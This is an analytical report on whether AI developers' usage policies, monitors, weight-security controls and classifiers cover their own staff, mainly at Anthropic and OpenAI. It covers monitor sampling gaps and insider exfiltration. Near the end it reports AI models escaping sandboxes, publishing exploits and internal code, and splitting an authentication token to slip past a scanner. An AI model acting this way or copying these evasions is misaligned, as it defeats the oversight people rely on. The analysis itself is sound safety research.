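On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes its Usage Policy as "intended to help our users stay safe" and to help ensure responsible use of its products and services. "Users" could include employees, since version 2.2 of the company's safety framework called staff "internal users". But the reference to products and services suggests that the policy is meant for customers, because a training snapshot or a research script is not a product or a service.

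Customers agree to a developer's terms when they sign up. An employee with an ordinary account has presumably agreed to them too, but one who reaches the model through a test script may never have seen them. That employee may still have to follow similar rules under an employment contract or an internal code of conduct, which outsiders can rarely read.

Whether the Usage Policy covers staff matters most for harms short of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the Usage Policy and to research on societal impacts. If the Usage Policy covers only customers, neither document forbids employees from using Claude for fraud, although the law does and the company's private rules probably do too.

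Readers can test OpenAI's and Google's usage policies in the same way, by checking how each policy defines "you" or "user", how a person accepts it, and what happens to someone who breaks it. If the only penalty is losing an account, the company probably wrote the policy for customers, however broad the definition. Employees left out of a policy may still have rules to follow, because companies tend to keep staff rules in internal documents. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its coding-agent monitor detects breaches of internal security and compliance rules, so it evidently has some, but it did not say whether they cover requests for help with weapons.

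Contractors may come under another document, the Vendor Code of Conduct that Anthropic requires its suppliers to follow. Anthropic summarises the code as covering legal compliance, labour and human rights, responsible sourcing, and data protection. Making a weapon would break the legal compliance requirement, but the summary includes nothing about what a vendor's workers may ask a model to do.

### What would replace an account ban

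The National (2026) reported on a group of users whose biology research worried Anthropic, partly because of the institution connected with a grant. Anthropic wrote that it was banning the accounts it could link to the activity and using its findings to improve detection. Its threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) covers misuse by outsiders between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic gives code names to the groups it has caught and estimates how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm.

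Banning a customer's account works because customers reach the model through it. An employee may have a chat account, a coding agent and access to a research cluster, so a ban would work only if the company withdrew all access at once.

Reviewers would also be likely to treat an employee's affiliation differently from an outsider's. Anthropic judged the biology research less innocent because of an institution linked to it. An employee's institution is Anthropic itself, where people have good reasons to ask alarming questions, so the affiliation would reassure a reviewer. This apparently happened with the high-risk transcripts from Anthropic's own teams on the contractor platforms.

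An employer can impose stronger penalties than a ban. It knows its employees' real names and can dismiss them or call the police, whereas a banned customer can try to open another account under a false identity. These penalties should deter staff from misuse, provided they think someone would notice.

Anthropic's plainest statement about catching employees is in an appendix to its February 2026 risk report, where it writes that the systems monitoring its servers and staff devices are "oriented toward catching outside cyberattackers and malicious human insiders". Security systems of this kind mainly look for attacks on the company, such as theft or intrusion, so they may not detect an employee who puts a dangerous question to an approved tool from an approved laptop.

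A colleague might report misuse instead, but only if they have seen the request. Anthropic gives its staff an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The emergency system best fits misuse by an employee. The anonymous channel fits less well because the policy no longer plainly requires safeguards against employee misuse, so the misuse may not violate it.

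### The proposal for internal usage policies

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, proposes that developers write separate usage policies for their own staff. It argues that if customers must agree to terms prohibiting dangerous misuse, employees should commit to comparable rules.

An internal usage policy would set out who may use each advanced internal model, for what work and under what conditions. Stix and colleagues suggest at least two tiers. Selected staff with security clearance, for example on a security research team, would have full access, while product or sales staff would have limited access or none. Staff might also have to complete training first. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable. The policy would also apply to AI systems, because agents increasingly use other models.

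The proposed process has several steps:

1. The developer adds capability thresholds for internal use to its safety framework.
2. An internal deployment team tests the model before staff receive it, sets up technical restrictions and reports to an oversight board.
3. The board decides whether staff may use the model at all.
4. If it approves, the board writes the usage policy for that model.

Stix and colleagues would prefer a board of outside experts, who have less of a conflict of interest than employees. For models that affect national security, they suggest government officials could fill this role.

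A third document, the oversight framework, would cover enforcement. The board could review usage patterns daily and audit people's permissions regularly, especially after a near miss. Software would flag unusual access and lock out anyone who broke the rules, the closest equivalent to an account ban. The developer would keep records so reviewers could reconstruct what happened.

Stix and colleagues designed these measures mainly to stop a scheming model from escaping human control, but they note that the same restrictions could help against human misuse. Limiting access would help, since employees cannot misuse a model they cannot open. It would do much less to stop a cleared researcher who has full access and a plausible reason for every request. Stopping that researcher would depend on the reviews, and the proposal does not explain how a reviewer would tell dangerous research from misuse.

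If only a small team could use a new model, Anthropic would also lose some informal testing. Its employees use new models widely and, according to the February report, are especially likely to report problems in the first few days. A developer could reduce this loss by opening access in stages, starting with the teams that have the best controls.

Even if a developer adopted the whole proposal, the public would probably not see the policy. Stix and colleagues suggest that the developer share it with the staff concerned and perhaps with a government agency, but give the public only an outline of the arrangements. They worry that publishing more about internal models would intensify competition between developers. An outsider could learn that a policy existed and who sat on the board, but not whether the policy forbade a particular use.

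Anthropic expects developers past its automated research threshold to need an internal usage policy, which suggests it does not think a policy for customers would be enough at that point.

In their proposal, Stix and colleagues also borrow from a Google DeepMind research paper, quoting it on restricting access to "vetted user groups and use cases". The paper is evidence that Google's researchers have considered such restrictions, but it does not establish what rules Google's employees work under.

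### Whether reviewers look for a model or a person

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues cited evidence suggesting that AI companies were not monitoring internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described several kinds of review.

| Review | Main target | Who handles the results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offline monitoring of internal agents | Misbehaving models | AI control researchers |
| Anthropic's security monitoring | Outside attackers and malicious insiders | Security team |
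| Anthropic's planned analysis of development records | Models, insiders and security threats | Not stated |
| OpenAI's coding-agent monitor | Misbehaving models, with some attention to internal rules | Safety oversight and security incident teams |

By 31 August 2026, Anthropic's offline monitoring covered coding and "most other forms" of internal agent use. The controls announced with it address employees' accidental use of less protected agents, not deliberate use.

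The August risk report, as quoted by thezvi, lists what the offline monitors look for:

- Serious violations of what the user wanted, or deception of the user
- Weakening of Anthropic's security or of broader safety
- Deliberate sabotage of the task
- Attempts by a model to make itself or other agents harder to observe
- Anything that contributes to one of eight routes by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe

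Almost all of these describe the model's conduct. In the first, the user is the victim.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of this monitoring in the same way. In February it reported that its supervisor model had caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, and all or nearly all of the examples in three smaller tests. These tests measured how well the model caught harmful actions by an AI agent, so they don't show how often it would catch an employee asking for something dangerous from an agent that complies.

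Anthropic's follow-up is also better suited to a faulty model than to a malicious employee. Staff decide how much effort a strange behaviour deserves. An investigation may lead the company to change how it trains later models, but that does nothing about an employee who misused the current one.

OpenAI's coding-agent monitor grades its alerts by severity. IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of agent runs in its first five months. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. Members of OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation teams reviewed the roughly 1,000 conversations that reached the moderate level.

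Many of these moderate alerts came from employees trying to make the agents misbehave. This is mildly encouraging, because a reviewer who finds that someone provoked the behaviour can ask whether that person had permission. Sending alerts to a security team also helps, because investigating staff is closer to a security team's normal work than to an alignment researcher's.

OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is good evidence that the monitor detects the agent behaviour that bothers honest users. The comparison does not measure how well it detects misuse, because an employee who sought and received help with a weapon would have good reason not to report it.

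Google's position is less clear. It gave METR information about how it monitors internal use, but apparently did not answer the Future of Life Institute's question about safeguards for staff. Neither fact shows whether Google's reviewers look for misuse by employees.

### Anthropic's plan to watch insiders

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals for improving the company's own protections. It defines the purpose of safeguards as preventing dangerous use of Anthropic's models through its products and "within Anthropic itself". This aim clearly covers dangerous use by staff, but the statement does not name a mechanism for preventing it.

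The roadmap's only current goal under safeguards is to build a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. It would search for patterns across many users and conversations. Such a search might also reveal an employee working on a weapon in small steps. However, Anthropic will start with possible cyberattacks on some of its product surfaces, so the system will first examine customers' use.

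Another Anthropic goal with the same deadline, "eyes on everything", comes closer to reviewing staff. Anthropic plans to use AI to search records of critical development work for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

Whether the search would find misuse depends on what Anthropic counts as critical development and concerning behaviour. Anthropic says the project is meant to prevent theft or sabotage of its models, keep them faithful to the constitution that describes their intended character, and make sure nobody has manipulated their training. An employee who secretly altered training data would be an obvious target, but one who asked a finished model how to spread a virus might not be doing development work, and the request might never enter the records.

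The goal was still open when Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026. In August, thezvi thought the company was not close to completing the group of measures that includes it. Anthropic has moved deadlines before. In May it postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on more basic improvements. That choice was defensible, but it is a reason not to assume the search will be working by 1 January.

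Anthropic redacts the public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. It shares the full version with all full-time employees, who can therefore hold the company to its plans in more detail than outsiders can. But a malicious employee could also use the full version to learn which protections to avoid.

### Whether anyone would notice a harmful request

If an employee asks an internal agent to plan experiments that would make a virus spread more easily, and the agent does the work well, it has not violated the user's wishes, deceived the user, sabotaged the task or hidden anything from the monitors. The eight routes to catastrophe include poisoned training data, hidden flaws in code and a model copying itself out of the company, but not a person making a weapon. Only "broader safety" on the monitors' list might apply, and Anthropic's example there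 is harm to the alignment of future models.

If the agent had instead pretended to help while giving wrong answers, the monitor could have flagged the conversation both for deceiving the user and for sabotaging the task. An agent that protected the public this way would be more likely to bring the employee to a reviewer's attention than one that helped.

The monitor might still catch the employee, because it is a capable language model and could flag an obviously dangerous conversation even without instructions to look for one. Anthropic's definition of misalignment is also broad enough to include a model willingly helping with a weapon, because a reasonable person would find that unethical. And a researcher who came across such a transcript would surely report it. But the statement "we monitor internal use" would be true even if the monitor did not check what the employee was trying to do.

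thezvi would add a category for anything the monitor cannot explain. That could help with an employee who disguised a project as a series of odd requests, but a direct request for help with a virus isn't hard to understand. For that, the company would have to do more than keep logs for 30 days: it would have to tell the monitor to look for harmful requests by people and send the alerts to someone with the authority to question an employee.

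A developer could test its oversight of employees' model use by having a red-teamer pose as an ordinary employee, send dangerous requests through the usual internal tools and record how long it takes for someone to get in touch. Only a few managers would need to know beforehand. Publishing the result would show outsiders how quickly reviewers notice misuse without showing them how to avoid detection.

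## Security measures and the insiders they leave out

Security is the one area where a developer can plainly say that its safeguards apply to staff. Employees who want a model's weights face most of the same barriers as an outside hacker, and some of them exist only because employees need a way in. It is harder to find out which employees a developer expects to stop. Since 14 May 2025, Anthropic's main security standard has not covered theft by the people with the best access to the weights.

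### How the controls act on an employee

In its May 2025 report on the AI Safety Level 3 protections, Anthropic described several controls that would make it harder for an employee to copy Claude Opus 4 and sell it.

Anthropic said in October 2024 that it aimed to end permanent high-level access to the weights and grant only the permissions each task needs. Under its two-party control, the employee would first need time-limited permission to reach the weights, which requires a security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. A thief therefore needs a convincing reason or an accomplice. The control is weaker against someone whose job regularly provides a convincing reason, because the colleague approves a stated purpose and may never see how the access is used.

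The security key mainly prevents impersonation. It stops an outsider with a stolen password from logging in, but not the key's owner. Anthropic's laptops also run only approved software, which would stop the employee from installing a tool made for theft, but an engineer's approved tools can usually copy files. Anthropic credits this control and its detection software only with blocking "less sophisticated malware".

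An employee might instead try to weaken the controls by editing the code behind them. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and a cryptographic signature on each change. Claude helps review routine changes.

The files then have to leave Anthropic's systems, which limit how fast data can flow out. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". With an invented size of 2 terabytes and two invented speeds, the copy would take:

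2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1,000 megabytes per second = 2,000 seconds ≈ 33 minutes

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

A thief could shrink the files to perhaps a quarter of their size by storing each weight less precisely, which would cut the slow copy to about six days. The security team would still have days to notice. Anthropic has not published its actual limits. In May 2025 it called them preliminary and expected to tighten them until undetected theft became very difficult.

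The controls also had gaps when they took effect. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some controls did not apply to some people or systems.

### Basic and sophisticated insiders

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic lists "internal employees" among the attackers its AI Safety Level 3 Security Standard should stop. It then excludes many of them in a footnote, which divides insiders by their access:

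- A **basic insider** has neither persistent nor time-limited access to "systems that process model weights".
- A **sophisticated insider** has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

Anthropic promises robust controls against basic insiders. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and so is any insider whom a state has compromised.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition is based on access rather than skill. An engineer with a login to the right server counts as a sophisticated insider, however careless, and a highly skilled hacker in the payroll department counts as a basic one.

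Three invented employees show how the definitions work. None of them is acting for a state.

| Employee | Access to systems that process weights | Category | Covered before 14 May 2025 | Covered by version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | None beyond the ordinary Claude app | Basic | Yes | Yes |
| Inference engineer, who maintains the servers that run Claude | Persistent | Sophisticated | Apparently yes | No |
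| Researcher | None today, but may request a week's access | Probably sophisticated | Apparently yes | Probably not |

Even the recruiter's case depends on a sensible reading of the policy, which does not define access to a system that processes weights. A server uses the weights to answer every prompt, so the phrase could cover everyone with a Claude account. Anthropic can't mean that, because it would then have no basic insiders. But a reader still can't tell whether the phrase covers only people who log in to those servers or everyone who runs experiments on them.

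The researcher fits both definitions. Until someone approves a request, the researcher has no access and looks like a basic insider, but being able to request access is enough to count as sophisticated. The broader reading is more likely, because in February 2026 Anthropic repeated only the definition of a sophisticated insider and kept the words "can request". On that reading, the excluded group includes everyone eligible to request access, even those who never do.

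Insiders whom Anthropic treats as out of scope are still subject to its controls. A researcher needs a security key and a colleague's approval. Two-party control applies mostly to sophisticated insiders, since a recruiter has nothing to request. The exclusion means that Anthropic does not have to show that its controls would stop an engineer or a researcher.

### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision" that amended a footnote. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard therefore apparently had to protect against an engineer stealing the weights for money, but the new wording did not require this. The change took effect eight days before Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4.

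Anthropic justified the change separately for each danger that required the standard. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to cause this, and thought the few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it saw the main danger as an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't generally require anyone to steal the weights.

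The reasoning holds up for sabotage but is weaker for weapons, because a single theft could produce the large number of users that Anthropic feared. A thief who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy, and Anthropic could not patch those copies as it patches a jailbreak. In its report the same month, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would give a thief "persistent and unfettered access", allowing the long, harmful exchanges central to its threat model. Probably very few employees would want to commit such a crime, as Anthropic could argue, but this makes a theft unlikely without reducing the harm it would cause.

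Critics also doubted that the revision was minor. Anthropic has not said what share of its staff can request access, and the share could be high because so many of them work on models. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal hackers, whom the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them whatever access that employee has. If Anthropic's controls can't stop an engineer who misuses their access, they may not stop hackers using an engineer's laptop. Two-party control helps because hackers with a single hijacked account can't approve their own request, but it helps less if the account has standing access.

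*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that model weights are never more secure than the systems of the company hosting them. It also argues that Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies whose computers it uses, but probably can't. However, Anthropic requires its partners to have their own insider threat protections, audit logs and approval procedures for access.

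It is unclear whether a partner's data-centre staff count as "insiders". Some readers of the policy had assumed that it excluded 50 to 100 people, while one critic calculated that a broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing a rough headcount, which would be of little use to a thief.

The timing suggests another motive. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". If it could not stop them then, it almost certainly could not have nine months earlier. Under the old wording, Anthropic would probably have struggled to show that it met the standard. Its policy would then have required equally strong interim measures or, failing those, tighter restrictions on the model. Anthropic may have believed that the old wording required more than the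 risk justified, but the amendment also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

### Security in 2026

Anthropic's February explanation is more candid than its 2025 one. In 2025 it wrote that the risk did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders, and in February it acknowledged that it could not yet provide that protection. Both explanations can be true, but readers learn only from the February one that the engineer in the table might succeed.

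The exclusion was still in place in August. According to rud.is, Anthropic added that no other frontier developer could reliably stop such attackers either. It also expected theft to become more tempting as it closed legitimate routes to Claude's abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder.

Both 2026 risk reports list ten notable security controls. Besides those already described, Anthropic lets only approved company devices authenticate to systems that hold weights, makes people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks. These measures protect much more against a thief with stolen credentials than against an engineer using an approved laptop in the office. Another control would affect the engineer too, because it prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's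 security perimeter.

Readers can't tell how complete these measures are. In the August report, as rud.is notes, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so two-party control could have important exceptions or none. Withholding the details from attackers is reasonable, but it also means outsiders can't check a claim such as "a second person must approve access."

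At the end of August, Anthropic described a company-wide security effort that had begun in early April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and made unexpected behaviour on its machines easier to see. These changes, especially the block on outbound traffic, would make a theft harder for the engineer.

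Cutting back standing access did not necessarily make the excluded group smaller, because an engineer who loses it but can still request access remains a sophisticated insider by Anthropic's definition. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts it removed. It was still cutting back standing access eighteen months after its October 2024 plan to end permanent access, which suggests that it had not fully carried out that plan.

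### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported OpenAI's best-known measures for its staff, which included stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of employees. The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI used "tenting", which limits information about a project to employees admitted to it, in developing its o1 model. It also required fingerprint scans for some labs, blocked unapproved internet connections from internal systems, and disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks.

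OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up the work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* quotes a spokesperson saying that OpenAI was "investing heavily" in security and privacy. The statement confirms the general effort but none of the specific measures, so the reported measures deserve less weight than a commitment in a safety framework.

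Tenting reduces the number of employees who could steal or misuse an unreleased model, but it does less to stop those who have access. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", although access later became more finely divided. These accounts do not show whether OpenAI expects its controls to stop an employee with legitimate access to the weights.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches each dangerous capability to a recommended level of security. The February 2025 version uses a scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which level 2 should stop most opportunistic professional attackers and level 3 is the first to cover insiders. Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. A model with dangerous biology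 skills could therefore have had the recommended security even if a determined employee could steal it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic used different methods, but neither required security that would stop every insider from stealing models that could help with weapons.

### Stealing a model and misusing it

Almost all these controls protect the weights. An employee who wants help with a weapon doesn't need to steal the weights, because they can ask an approved tool. Limits on outbound data don't stop the employee from taking the answers out, because text files are so small. A limit that would make a stolen model take 23 days to transfer would let out a thousand pages of plain text, about 2 megabytes, in two seconds.

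The same is true of people who gain unauthorized access. In the API key incident that The Next Web reported, contractors accessed Mythos Preview but took no weights, so Anthropic could truthfully say that its weight security had held.

Some security measures limit misuse. Restricting access to an unreleased model keeps employees outside the approved group from using it, and two-party control makes it harder to load a model onto a research machine where no classifier runs. Neither measure screens what people ask once they have access.

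In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders only from its standard on theft. Its promise to withstand persistent attempts at misuse was in a separate standard with no such exclusion. In an appendix to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the misuse and theft aims as two bullet points, then declared sophisticated insiders out of scope "for the above bullet points". Read literally, this means Anthropic no longer aims for its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to withstand misuse by the inference engineer, and probably not by the researcher either, though they should still withstand misuse by the recruiter.

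The exclusion may be loosely worded, because the reason Anthropic gives elsewhere in the report concerns only the theft of weights. Anyone assessing a claim that Anthropic's misuse safeguards cover staff should ask the company whether it meant the exclusion to apply to misuse, and how many employees can request access to the systems that process the weights.

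## Which model versions the safeguards cover

Security controls can protect every version of a model in much the same way, because they guard files. Safeguards against misuse take separate work for each version, so a developer's statement about "our models" can be true of the version it sells but false of others its staff use every day.

Coverage is easiest to judge for the released model. An employee who opens the public app on an ordinary account presumably gets the same classifiers as a customer. Coverage is less certain for internal tools, where Anthropic's biology screening was only partial in February 2026. Staff may also use snapshots saved during training, helpful-only models, models that will never be released, and the released model with fewer classifiers.

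### One set of weights, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the system card, they have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and runs behind extra classifiers. Mythos 5 has "relevant safeguards lifted", and its first outside users were vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who defend critical software.

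Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The same must be true of Fable 5 without its classifiers, since the two models have identical weights. A classifier is therefore part of a deployment, meaning a model offered to particular people through a particular interface, so whether a model has a biology classifier depends on the deployment.

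The product name may not show which safeguards a model has. According to the system card, Anthropic's older classifiers against chemical and biological weapons accompany all its recent frontier models, which suggests that the version of Mythos 5 its partners use still has them. But Anthropic also describes the Mythos 5 it evaluated as "without safeguards". Testers and partners may have had different set-ups. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on the live internet, Anthropic specified that the model was running without cyber safeguards, which readers could not have known from the name.

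Fable 5's safeguards also vary by interface and date. When one of the new classifiers triggers, the apps automatically switch to an Opus model and tell the user. The Messages API, which programmers use to build their own software, doesn't switch by default. Anthropic changed how the classifier for frontier AI development behaves, and revised the system card to match two days after publishing it.

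Some protection comes from the app's system prompt, the standing instructions that the app adds to each conversation. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Anthropic later found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. An employee whose script sends requests straight to the model doesn't get those instructions unless the script includes them.

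Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so every copy of the model has them, but they can get weaker from one version to the next. For example, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

It is unclear which set-up employees get. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives examples of Mythos 5 in use inside Anthropic, including one in which a product engineer adds an optional setting to two Claude Code tools. Evidently, people whose jobs don't require lifted safeguards also used the model. But Anthropic also calls the underlying model "Mythos 5", so the name alone does not show that the engineer worked without classifiers.

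Anthropic almost certainly exempts its own researchers from at least one of Fable 5's classifiers. That classifier targets work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips, and Anthropic added it to avoid speeding up other developers. Many of Anthropic's researchers train large models as their main work, so a claim that staff have "all of Fable 5's safeguards" would be hard to believe. A narrower claim that the biology classifier covers staff would be more credible and more useful to outsiders.

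### Snapshots from before release

Unless Anthropic says otherwise, the test results in its system card come from the final snapshots of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Employees may have used earlier snapshots, which can behave quite differently.

thezvi recounts a bug early in the training run that led to both products. Anthropic had prepared examples in which a model reports its own bad behaviour. The bug meant that the model learned to commit the bad behaviour as well as report it. The snapshot from that stage was roughly twice as susceptible as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point to prefilling, a trick in which someone writes the start of a harmful answer and the model carries on. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the error. Nothing suggests that staff used the faulty snapshot for ordinary work, but the case shows that a snapshot can lack refusals that customers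 will later take for granted.

Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its staff worked with earlier versions that behaved worse. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes an early version that escaped a restricted environment and then posted the exploit on public websites. In another case the model made internal code public against the user's wishes, and in a third it shut down more jobs than the user had asked. Anthropic traced nearly all the severe incidents to earlier internal versions and called the final one "greatly improved". Customers got the final version, so evidence that it behaves well does not apply to the earlier versions that staff had used.

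### Helpful-only models

Removing the classifiers from Mythos 5 leaves its trained refusals in place, but a helpful-only model has no trained refusals. Anthropic included a helpful-only version when it checked whether its new model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Refusals would confuse such a check because they lower the score, just as deliberately poor answers do.

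xAI and Z.ai probably reported restricting staff access to these models in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), though Z.ai apparently did not do so again in 2026. Anthropic does not generally use helpful-only models for everyday work, but a reader would also want to know who approves access, how many people have it and when it ends. A researcher with permission to run a biology test can ask the same model about something else, so the company would also have to compare the logs with the approved purpose.

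### Model 2

Axios notes that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, employees use the internal-only Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of the "many different exploratory versions of models" that it routinely trains and evaluates but doesn't intend to release.

"Exploratory" is an odd word for Model 2, which is in heavy daily use, and it fits some of Anthropic's other unreleased models better. According to thezvi, the same report describes Model 1, which is broadly similar to Mythos 5 and which Anthropic does not expect to deploy widely even inside the company. It also describes an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained to chase rewards, to see how the habit would spread. Customer safeguards would make little sense on a model built for that experiment, but the case for them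 is much stronger for a working tool like Model 2.

Model 2 was also probably the best model Anthropic had at the time. On CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85% could fully replace its research staff. On a broader index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. Neither figure measures how much a model could help with weapons. Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

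Developers usually don't have to finish a model's misuse safeguards until they release it, and Model 2 has no release date. Anthropic's framework does not clearly require the safeguards earlier. Some of the engineering is also specific to each model. The linear probe in Anthropic's newest published classifier design takes the main model's activations as input, so engineers would have to train a new probe for a model with different weights. A classifier that takes only text as input would transfer more easily.

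Safeguard testing is also tied to release. Before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic's staff, the UK AI Security Institute and participants in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people who find flaws) tried to break its cyber safeguards. Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That result applies to Fable 5 with its classifiers in place, so it would not show that anyone had built or tested equivalent safeguards for Model 2.

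Anthropic may have connected classifiers to Model 2 anyway, but neither Axios nor thezvi reports whether it did. The usual argument for exempting staff is that the company knows who they are. That argument would apply here too, but its strength depends on why Anthropic is holding the model back. thezvi suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. If danger is the reason, the employees who can use it should face closer screening than Fable 5's customers do.

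The monitoring that Anthropic has described would be a poor substitute for this. As thezvi summarises it, one monitor reads a 25% sample of prompts and answers from the most common coding agents, where the agent might take an action with real effects. Anthropic also samples 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. It excludes steps in which the model uses no tools. A plain question about a virus involves no tools, so it would probably fall under the 0.02%. If an employee asked 24 such questions, the chance that the monitor would read at least one is:

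1 − 0.9998²⁴ ≈ 0.005

That is about one in 200, and the monitor would then have to recognise the question as misuse, which is not its main purpose. Anthropic logs most of the traffic it doesn't monitor, so it could search for the questions later if it had a reason to.

### Reviews before staff use

A developer can also assess a model before employees get it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that Mythos Preview went to staff first and then to a small set of customers. Employees used it widely in research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could take most of the actions that worried Anthropic, but it did not have permission to manage access controls.

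For this model, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider use by internal agents. By Anthropic's own account, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored staff use, and long tasks on networked systems were hard to test in so short a time. Verma and Tkeshelashvili stress how much the review missed and conclude that control should depend less on advance testing and more on staged access, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

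That seems right for a model that misbehaves, since nobody can watch a week-long task in a day. It matters less for misuse, because testers can find out within hours whether a model answers questions about pathogens. But the review focused on alignment, and the *Alignment Risk Update* excludes "intentional misuse" from the threat it assesses.

Anthropic's review of Model 2 before staff use was much shorter than a pre-release review. thezvi reports that it consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and that its evidence came mostly or entirely from older snapshots. Anthropic also began with a limited rollout in parts of the company with better controls. The rollout was probably the more valuable precaution, because it produced evidence about the version staff would use.

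thezvi accepts the practical reasons for a short review but questions the order. If internal use is the most dangerous stage, the main review should arguably come before it. The obvious objection is cost, since a full review would keep a finished model from the whole company for weeks. thezvi's answer is that developers will increasingly have to accept the expense.

In November 2026, Amodei announced a 14-day wait before new models can be used for capabilities research, which is a restriction on use and not a review. It applies "for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Employees could still use the model for product code or customer support on the first day. The 14 days start when training ends, so the wording doesn't clearly cover snapshots that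 researchers use earlier. It is also unclear whether a model only somewhat better than its predecessor, such as Model 2, would count as advancing the frontier.

Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He optimistically supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of capability, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total. His objection concerns the speed of AI progress. Two weeks could still be quite useful against misuse by staff if Anthropic spent them testing the model and connecting classifiers to it.

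### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company's tests failed to predict how an internal model would behave when staff used it. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had limited and monitored its use inside the company.

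In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The benchmark's public instructions asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

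In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole token. The model disclosed this in its comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI's existing controls, which were designed around single actions, were inadequate.

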